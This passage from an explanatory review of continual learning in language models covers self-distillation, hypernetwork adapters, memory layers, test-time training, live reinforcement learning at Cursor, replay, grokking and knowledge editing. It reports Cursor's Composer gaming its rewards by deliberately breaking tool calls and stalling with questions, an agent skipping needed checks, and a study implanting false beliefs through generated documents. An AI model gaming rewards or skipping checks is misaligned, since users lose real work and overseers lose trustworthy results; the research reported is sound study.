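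SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes four times as long, because the student has to generate an answer for every example. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. The student can also learn to copy irrelevant phrases from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there is no text. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises SDFT for treating the teacher's answer as the complete solution, which favours new learning over stability as strongly as possible.

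SDPO, the technique that Epoch AI's models failed to match, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and applies the same idea to feedback. The teacher sees a comment on the student's attempt instead of a worked example. As *MulFeRL* (2026) explains, this turns a written comment into a signal for every token, without a separate reward model or a second attempt. SDPO suits the payments example well because "store this in cents" is that kind of comment.

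Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a similar method to train its commercial model Composer 2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trained the model to match the improved predictions it made with the reminder. But Cursor did this before releasing the model.

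### Adapters made directly from a document

Distillation needs a new round of training for every lesson. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, avoid this by training a second network to produce the adapter. A network that produces weights for another network is a hypernetwork. Theirs has its own weights φ, and turns a document c into an adapter H_φ(c). While training the hypernetwork, they minimise

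KL( p_θ(y|x, c) ‖ p_θ₊H(y|x) ), with H = H_φ(c),

averaged over many documents and questions x. The first distribution comes from the model when it can read the document, and the second from the same model with the adapter but no document. The main model's own weights θ never change.

Once trained, the hypernetwork converts the frozen model's activations on a document into a rank-8 adapter in one pass. For a long document, it makes an adapter for each chunk and joins them into one of higher rank. The three payments corrections could go in a single short document, and the agent would have a new adapter in under a second, with no further training.

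Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary distillation, which needs practice questions about each document. They mostly tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One set of questions required the model to combine facts from different parts of a long text.

| Method | Score, relative to reading the text | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation with 5 practice questions | 70% | 73 seconds |
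| Distillation with 25 practice questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |

The relative scores make the method look somewhat better than it is, because even when the model could read the text, it scored only 0.34 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer. On two other sets of questions about long documents, Doc-to-LoRA scored only about half as high as reading the documents did. It did very well at storing a single fact. After training on texts of up to 256 tokens, it could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the base model could read at once.

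The adapters also interfere with unrelated knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues made one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. It scored 0.10, while the unmodified model with the same sentence in its context scored 0.20. Ordinary distillation on the sentence did no harm. They suspect that the adapter interfered because the hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document it was given. An adapter about cents might therefore make the coding agent worse at other tasks, although adding unrelated questions to the training data could help.

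Most of the computation goes into training the hypernetwork, before it is used. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights, and Charakorn and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on about 3.2 million texts, using eight GPUs. They also trained separate hypernetworks for other base models.

A continual learner would accumulate many adapters, and Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that keeping one per document can become unsustainable in a continuous stream. They merge the hypernetwork's internal summaries of several documents and generate a single adapter from the result, which worked better than merging finished adapters. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a newer generator, CLIK, that produces the adapter weights for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's weights independently.

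*vSFT* (2026) applies hypernetworks to agents, a setting even closer to the payments example. A supervisor comments on the agent's work, and the hypernetwork uses the comments to update the agent's weights repeatedly while it is in use. People can store and edit the lessons behind such adapters as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when the agent needs them, which would keep one of the main advantages of notes.

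### Changing a few memory slots

Another way to limit damage is to choose more carefully which weights to change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a memory layer, which replaces part of an ordinary layer with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of trainable weights. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys best match its current activity and combines their values. Each of the layer's four lookups uses only 32 slots, so most of the table is unused for any given token.

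Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues look for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. They score slot i as

score(i) = [ c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) ] · log[ (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ],

where c(i) counts how often the new batch uses the slot, N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and n(i) is how many of those batches use it. Search engines use a similar formula, TF-IDF, to find the distinctive words in a document.

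With 1,000 reference batches, a slot that receives 4% of the new batch's lookups and appears in nine reference batches scores 0.04 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.18. A slot that receives 10% of the lookups but appears in every reference batch scores 0.10 × log(1), which is zero. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots. If the payments agent had a memory layer, the corrections would change slots that respond to this project's handling of money, but not those that help with Python in general.

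Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well by changing just 500 memory slots at a time. Some of the advantage came from using a different training algorithm, but sparse memory finetuning still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

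Each update changes only about half a million weights, but the method requires a model with a memory layer, and Lin and colleagues pretrained theirs with one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pretraining, and also reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights as it works through an input. These are its fast weights, W. In the basic version, the model calculates a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each token and takes one small training step,

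Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L( f(kᵢ; Wᵢ₋₁), vᵢ ),

where f is the small network made of the fast weights, L measures its error and η is the learning rate. The fast weights learn to produce the value when they receive the key, and so store what the model has read.

Earlier versions usually needed special layers and training from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead use a table of weights that every standard language model already has, the last one in each of its feedforward blocks. They update it after each chunk of text, typically 512 to 1,024 tokens:

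Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + η VᵢᵀZᵢ.

Zᵢ holds the network's activity for each token in chunk i, and Vᵢ holds targets calculated from the tokens that follow. Each update links a pattern of activity to what came next. For a single pattern z with target v, the update adds η·v·zᵀ to the weights, so if z occurs again, the layer's output moves towards v.

After Monday's correction, the payments agent's fast weights would link code about amounts of money to whole numbers, and the agent might get the next function right in the same session. But the text is the only training signal, so the fast weights would also store links from the agent's own wrong code.

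Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, one with in-place updates and one without. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the updates raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens they lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1%. The updates add very little to the time and memory needed to run the model, so most of the extra computing is in the additional training.

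The method resets the fast weights at the end of each document so that nothing carries over to the next. The fast weights are therefore temporary memory, like the context window, and the agent would start Wednesday with Monday's original weights. A developer could keep the fast weights between sessions, but the update rule only adds links, so outdated or mistaken ones would presumably build up.

### Learning from live use at Cursor

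Cursor frequently updates the weights of a commercial model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how the company was training its coding model, Composer, on customers' use of it and could release a new version as often as every five hours.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the weights by

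Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π_θ(y|x),

where A is how much better the response y turned out than expected. A positive A makes the response more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely. Cursor then runs the new version through its tests and releases it if it finds no significant decline. Short cycles matter because the feedback then comes from almost exactly the model that Cursor is training.

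Jackson and colleagues report modest gains from an experiment in which some users did real work with an updated version of Composer 1.5. The updated version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done.

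Cursor's system is near the border between regular retraining and continual learning, because it updates the model several times a day but tests each version first. It also learns from all its users at once, in large batches because the signal is noisy. Three corrections about cents would hardly affect it, since they would be a tiny part of a batch and other projects may store money as decimals. At most, Composer might become slightly more likely to check how a project stores money before writing code. Cursor was exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which could learn such a convention.

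A smaller company would also find this method hard to copy, because it needs a very large number of users as well as the computing power to retrain the whole model. Cursor first used it on Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) puts Tab's use at over 400 million requests a day.

### Replaying stored experience

A company with a single agent has far less data, so it needs to get more out of each experience. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this by replay. A developer can connect an agent to it by changing one line of code.

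CLaaS runs the agent's model on one GPU and trains an adapter on another. It stores each attempt, with its reward, in a replay buffer. Once the buffer holds enough attempts, the trainer repeatedly draws a random batch, updates the adapter and loads it into the running model. CLaaS discards each attempt after a limited number of updates.

Old attempts can mislead the trainer because an earlier version of the model produced them. CLaaS therefore compares the probability of each response under the current model with its probability when the agent gave it. If ρ is the ratio between the two and A is again the advantage, training maximises the sum of

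min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good response, with A = 1, has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.15. Then ρ is 1.5, but the formula counts it as 1.2, and making the response still more likely would earn nothing. This stops the trainer from pushing too far on the basis of one old attempt.

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios in which the model had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups of 20 and trained on each group in turn. The table compares results from three training algorithms with results from learning from examples in the context window, all averaged over nine runs.

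| Method | Success on later groups, before training on them | Final success on all groups | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

SDPO was far better than the other two, probably because it learns from written feedback as well as a score. It could also reuse each attempt for up to 50 updates, while the others became unstable beyond about 25. The final scores include scenarios that the model had trained on, but its 61.2% on later groups shows that it had learned something more general. The in-context method was a weak baseline, since it did slightly worse than no learning. Fallah and colleagues did not compare CLaaS with systems that take notes more carefully, such as ACE.

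CLaaS could store the payments agent's three attempts with the developer's comments, and SDPO could use each comment dozens of times to adjust the adapter. But three attempts might be too few to start training. The experiment ran on two H100s, which is cheap compared with Cursor's system but would not be if every customer needed their own pair.

### Saving the training for later

The two-speed theory of memory suggests another schedule, in which a system records experience as it happens and trains on it during a quiet period, as Google Research's sleep method does. Charakorn and colleagues also mention Cartridges, a 2025 method that uses spare "sleep-time" computation to distil long texts into a saved pattern of internal activity. The model loads this pattern alongside a prompt, so the method is closer to a memory bank than to a change in the weights.

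An offline phase makes slow methods more practical. In one test by Charakorn and colleagues, ordinary distillation with 20 practice questions reached 51% of the score the model gets when it reads the passage, and 65% with 100 questions. Doc-to-LoRA reached 87%, but the researchers expect distillation to overtake it with hundreds or thousands of questions. Distillation already took more than ten minutes per passage with 100 questions. A user would not want to wait that long for an answer, but a company could run the training overnight.

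Over the weekend, such a system could review all three payments corrections together. It could write out the general rule, create practice tasks for other parts of the program, and mix in ordinary coding problems to reduce forgetting. It could then run the team's tests on the new adapter before the next work week. But the agent would have made the same mistake three times by then. Training every night might have prevented the second and third mistakes, but on Monday night the system would have had only the refund correction and would have needed to guess whether the rule applied to invoices.

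## Does training on new experience change a model's concepts or only its answers?

After a weekend of training on its three corrections, the payments agent would probably store a $9 shipping fee as 900. The shipping code would look the same whether training had changed how the model represents money in this program or had only made whole numbers more likely in code that resembles the corrected functions.

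### What would count as a change of concept

One sign that training has changed a model's concepts is that the model uses the new knowledge in inferences it wasn't trained to make. Suppose the agent has to block refunds above $50. If it has learned that amounts are stored in cents, it will compare the stored amount with 5000. If it has only learned to write whole numbers, it may compare the amount with 50 and block every refund above 50 cents.

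Related beliefs should also change, but unrelated ones should not. The agent should expect old records in the payments database to hold cents, but it shouldn't start storing temperatures in hundredths of a degree.

Researchers can also look for a change inside the network, using interpretability methods that read or alter its internal activity. Test answers alone may not reveal such a change, because a model that has memorised a list of cases can give the same answers as one that has learned a general rule.

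A model could pass all these tests by fitting a new fact into concepts it already had. Refactoring would also have to improve the model's work on old problems, as it did for the student with her equations.

### A network that replaced memorised sums with a rule

Training can reorganise a network. The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside the network.

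Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. The network soon got all its training questions right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

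The finished network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network calculates its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for a and b using the formula for the cosine of a sum, which the student recovered from linear maps. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score close to

Σₖ cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 ),

adding up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1.

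With a single frequency, the network could easily confuse the correct answer with some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, it would score about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the correct answer.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its error much larger, whereas keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

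They then measured how much the network had relied on the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. The network memorised the training questions in the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the general algorithm for those questions, though its scores hardly changed. Its accuracy on new questions jumped only after that, as it shed the memorised answers.

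The change depended on weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. DreamCoder similarly favours simpler solutions by penalising long programs.

This network started from random weights, learned one task and saw the same questions thousands of times. A deployed agent would see far less repetition and would have to preserve a great deal of existing knowledge. The process can also reverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training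 on too little data.

### Traces of grokking in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three large language models also add by trigonometry. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and combine two helices to get the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the models only after training, so their results don't show whether the models began by memorising sums.

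*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) offers evidence of the process itself, from ten versions of OLMoE saved during its pretraining. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The route a text takes is a record of how the model processes it. After the model's error on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes for different texts kept growing more alike, and scores on related benchmark questions rose. This happened at different times for different material, with longer delays for harder texts. Li and colleagues think the model was finding structure that many texts share, which would be close to refactoring.

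However, similar routes are only indirect evidence of shared concepts. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues also point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) that each saved version of OLMoE was fine-tuned before it was tested, so pretraining alone may not explain the delay. They trained much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner for sentences whose key phrase had appeared in the training text than for others.

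As the models caught up on the unfamiliar phrases, their internal activity indicated more reliably whether a sentence was grammatical, and it spread over more independent directions. So the way the models represented grammar changed, but if training had merged many representations into a few, one might have expected fewer directions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more modest account of grokking in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, concluding that it connected stored facts to an existing way of reasoning without creating a new one. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", then asked questions that required two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. The networks first learned to chain the facts they had practised combining. Over a long grokking phase, they learned to chain facts they had seen only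 separately. Extra practice questions produced the same internal steps in less than a third of the training time.

After a grokked network was taught 2,000 new facts, it could quickly use one as the first step in a chain of reasoning but not as the second. The networks in this experiment reuse the same weights at every layer, unlike standard language models, so the details may not apply to them. Still, a network that has found a general method doesn't necessarily apply it to everything it learns later.

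### Naming a city from its distances

A deployed model already has many concepts, so the more relevant experiments start with a trained language model. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", was from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement identified the place. When the researchers asked which city it was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It also often picked a typical food correctly, which required working out the country.

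In another task, the model was trained on individual input-output pairs from 19 functions with meaningless names. It could write definitions of most of the simple ones, but had trouble with functions that both multiplied and added. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's context window instead of training on them, it did worse on every task. They had chosen tasks that suited fine-tuning and didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples. Even so, fine-tuning's ability to combine many observations that reveal nothing individually is useful for a continual learner.

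Abram Demski saw in this result the larger possibility of a system that draws every conclusion that follows from what it has learned, adds the patterns it can infer from those conclusions, and repeats the process. He calls the end point the "inductive closure" of human knowledge. But the tasks fit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's objection, in their debate, that the model had only put a new label on old ideas. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and about adding 14, and none of the tasks required a concept that it lacked.

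### What fine-tuning changed inside

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to Benson-Tilsen's interpretation by comparing the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, before and after fine-tuning. The paper repeated the city and function tasks, along with one in which the model learned always to choose the risky option or always the safe one.

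They trained an adapter on a single layer. If h is the layer's normal output for a text x, the adapter changes it to

h′ = h + v(x).

The vector v pointed in nearly the same direction, or its exact opposite, for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, although it could in principle depend on the text in complicated ways. A fixed vector added like this is called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter, and these worked at least as well on the city, function and risk tasks. For the model trained to be safe, the direction matched words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and similar words in other languages.

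Their explanation is that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes, and fine-tuning pushes the model's activity towards it. Answers then change across many topics, although no concept has been rebuilt. This supports Benson-Tilsen, but the evidence is weaker for cities and functions. The vectors in those cases had no readable meaning, differed between training runs, and didn't resemble the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code name.

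Training that improves a model's reasoning may also work largely through existing concepts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors gave nearly the same gains in mathematics as reinforcement learning on the full model. An adapter usually closed the remaining gap. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vector in the last layer mostly made an answer more likely to start with words like "To" or "Step".

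These experiments do not show that training never builds new features. *Steering LLM Reasoning* takes as a working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. All the experiments used tasks that the model's existing concepts could handle, so a small change was enough.

### When a new fact reaches its consequences

A new fact should change a model's answers to other questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether this happens. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the test with the musician Prince. If a developer changes who the model names as Prince's sibling, the model should give the new person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also name the new person as the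 sibling of the label's founder. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact in the context window worked better than any method they tried for changing the weights.

Models sometimes can't use a new fact in reverse, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model that learns from training text that Alma Reyes (an invented author) wrote *The Salt Road* may be unable to say who wrote *The Salt Road*. This failure didn't occur in the function task, where GPT-3.5 could work out an input from an output after training only in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could use what it already knew about inverting functions, but that it has no earlier knowledge linking an arbitrary author to a book.

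In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models could recall at least 97% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required using two of them in sequence. For example, a model might learn that a protein is found in embryos and that a drug targets that protein. It would often fail to name the drug when asked what targets proteins found in embryos.

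Dai and colleagues then copied the model's representation of the question's subject from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. Copying adds no information, so the model must have stored the facts where the rest of its calculation didn't use them. The researchers needed the correct answers to find the best layers, so these figures measure a potential gain that a deployed system couldn't achieve this way.

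Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied the same problem for facts that replace old ones. If training changes a woman's citizenship to Japanese, the model will say that she is a citizen of Japan. But when asked who leads the country she is a citizen of, it often names the leader of her old country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% when the questions relied on their original facts.

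Shi measured one model's activity at the phrase that refers to her country, in a layer whose output the model uses to find the country's leader. Before training, this activity was closer to the representation of the new country than the old one in 23% of questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was only 38%. Training had changed the answer to the direct question, but in most questions the representation used in the next step was still closer to the old country.

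Shi's method, LEGIBLE, therefore trains the representation as well. It adds the penalty

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the model's activity at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and e is the original model's activity when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A similar penalty keeps the representations of other people's countries where they were. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

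| Training method | Two-step questions correct | Similar facts about others still correct | Unrelated facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| Practice questions from another model | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 43% | 79% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 23% | 16% | 55% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

With LEGIBLE, the model used new facts more reliably than its old ones, but it got wrong a third of the similar questions about other people that it had previously answered correctly. The method also requires the new fact to point to something the model already represents, such as Japan. It makes an existing concept available in a new place but offers no way to build a missing one.

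Dai and colleagues also developed a training method that copies the pattern from a late layer to a middle one. It nearly doubled one model's accuracy on two-step questions in their own tests, but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's. Dai and colleagues taught the models the facts for both steps, while Shi replaced the fact for one step and relied on old knowledge for the other.

Models took these tests without writing out the intermediate step. An agent that first writes "she is a citizen of Japan" can then look up Japan's leader, so the weakness may matter less in practice. However, Dai and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning helped much less than copying the representation.

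Another approach is to train a model on a new fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) puts each new fact in a story, has the model write questions that combine it with older knowledge, and trains the model on the reasoning. This substantially improved the model's answers to complex questions. Shi's results are a reason for some caution, because practice questions helped only when the answer had already appeared in the training text.

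### How deeply a model believes a new fact

Varied training material can produce much deeper changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including one that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbooks, that presented it as true. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with directly editing selected weights. They say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like ordinary knowledge, which means using it in other contexts, keeping to it when challenged, and representing it internally like a true statement.

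Models trained on the documents used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They usually stood by it when told their training had included something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. The prompt also influenced code and estimates, but prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure. Direct editing did poorly on all of these tests.

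Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. After document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it gave similar results for the prompt, whose effects were easy to undo, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, still identified most of them and failed only on the most plausible claims, which were about recent events.

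Training worked less well the more a claim conflicted with the model's other knowledge. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A model that had reorganised its physics around the new law would not do both. The documents also spelled out some of the consequences of each claim, so the model didn't have to infer all of them. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, and that larger systems of connected beliefs remain to be tested.

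### Learning from the model's own work

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the model should learn and supplied the training material. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown a deployed model reorganising its concepts from its own experience. Cursor comes closest to training a deployed model continually, but the gains it reported could come from better habits rather than changed concepts.

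The results from CLaaS are harder to interpret. Its model also got better at resisting persuasion in new scenarios, which could mean that it learned a new concept or that the adapter pushed it towards an existing concept of firmness, as the steering vectors did for caution. Fallah and colleagues measured only the model's success, so we can't tell which happened.

Wang and colleagues mention crosscoders, which compare two versions of a model and separate the features they share from those found in only one. Researchers could apply a crosscoder to a deployed model before and after months of updates, then check whether any new feature also improved the model's performance on old problems. Following the change as it happened would be harder. Nanda and colleagues could track the growth of the addition algorithm only because they had already worked out what the finished network was doing.

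## How weak are the early versions, and why?

A deployed model could get much better at its job without reorganising its concepts. Until recently it was hard to tell how much better, because researchers tested note-taking agents and weight updates on different tasks. In 2026 several groups compared the two directly. They found real but often small gains, and no method suited every kind of change.

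### New subjects, changed facts and noisy trends

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) applies eight methods to the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite a prompt or a set of notes (GEPA and ACE), and two train on example answers (supervised fine-tuning and SDFT). Two use reinforcement learning (a variant of SDPO, and GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The last two, Cartridges and in-place test-time training, compress what the model has read.

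The model learned in stages, and the researchers tested it on every stage's questions after each one. Let R(i, j) be its score on stage j after learning stage i, with i = 0 before any learning. With K stages, the average effect of later learning on earlier stages is

BWT = Σ [ R(K, k) − R(k, k) ] / (K − 1), for k = 1 to K − 1.

Researchers call this backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer,

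FWT = Σ [ R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) ] / (K − 1), for k = 2 to K,

measures how much earlier learning helped with a stage the model hadn't reached yet.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level. But the scoring may have exaggerated GEPA's forgetting. Each subject required its own answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could fail at finance just because it specified the wrong format. A developer could also keep the old prompt and switch between the two.

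The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned some of the changes without that loss. SDFT did badly, and its score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Harrington and colleagues had altered SDFT to use the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so training pulled the model back towards the old answers.

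Cleaning the data removed much of the damage. Many of the "changes" were only formatting edits, and the marking had given no credit for nearly correct answers. After these fixes, SDFT preserved unchanged facts but didn't learn the new ones. GRPO and the SDPO variant each reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning still did best, but a lead of this size is weak evidence because each original test set had only 50 changed facts.

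The order reversed in a third experiment, where the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by then only one future year was left, with 50 test reports. That is about six more correct answers than guessing would give.

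### Agents that remember and stop checking

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on work closer to a job. The agent, which used Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to one financial database. It learned only from its own attempts and the automatic verdicts on them. The researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task.

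In the context-only version, the scaffold replayed full records of earlier attempts. The table shows the policy that worked best, which kept one successful attempt per task until space ran out.

| What changes | Software repair | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
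| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. GRPO added another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the averages, but it also raised the average under the three other policies for choosing what to keep.

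With records to consult, the agent searched the code less, looked up app instructions less and finished sooner. It also skipped checks that it still needed. On one run's final database task, it submitted an answer in all 16 attempts without ever querying the database. In one attempt at another task, dividing a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, it asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and submitted. When the agent also had GRPO training, it worked out the correct share and read its requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, compared with 10 without GRPO.

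Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO restored the checking because it rewards whole attempts that succeed, including the checks in them. They do not claim that the checks caused the higher scores. On one database task, agents succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts when they always ran a query first, and in 6 when they never did.

### How much do frontier agents gain?

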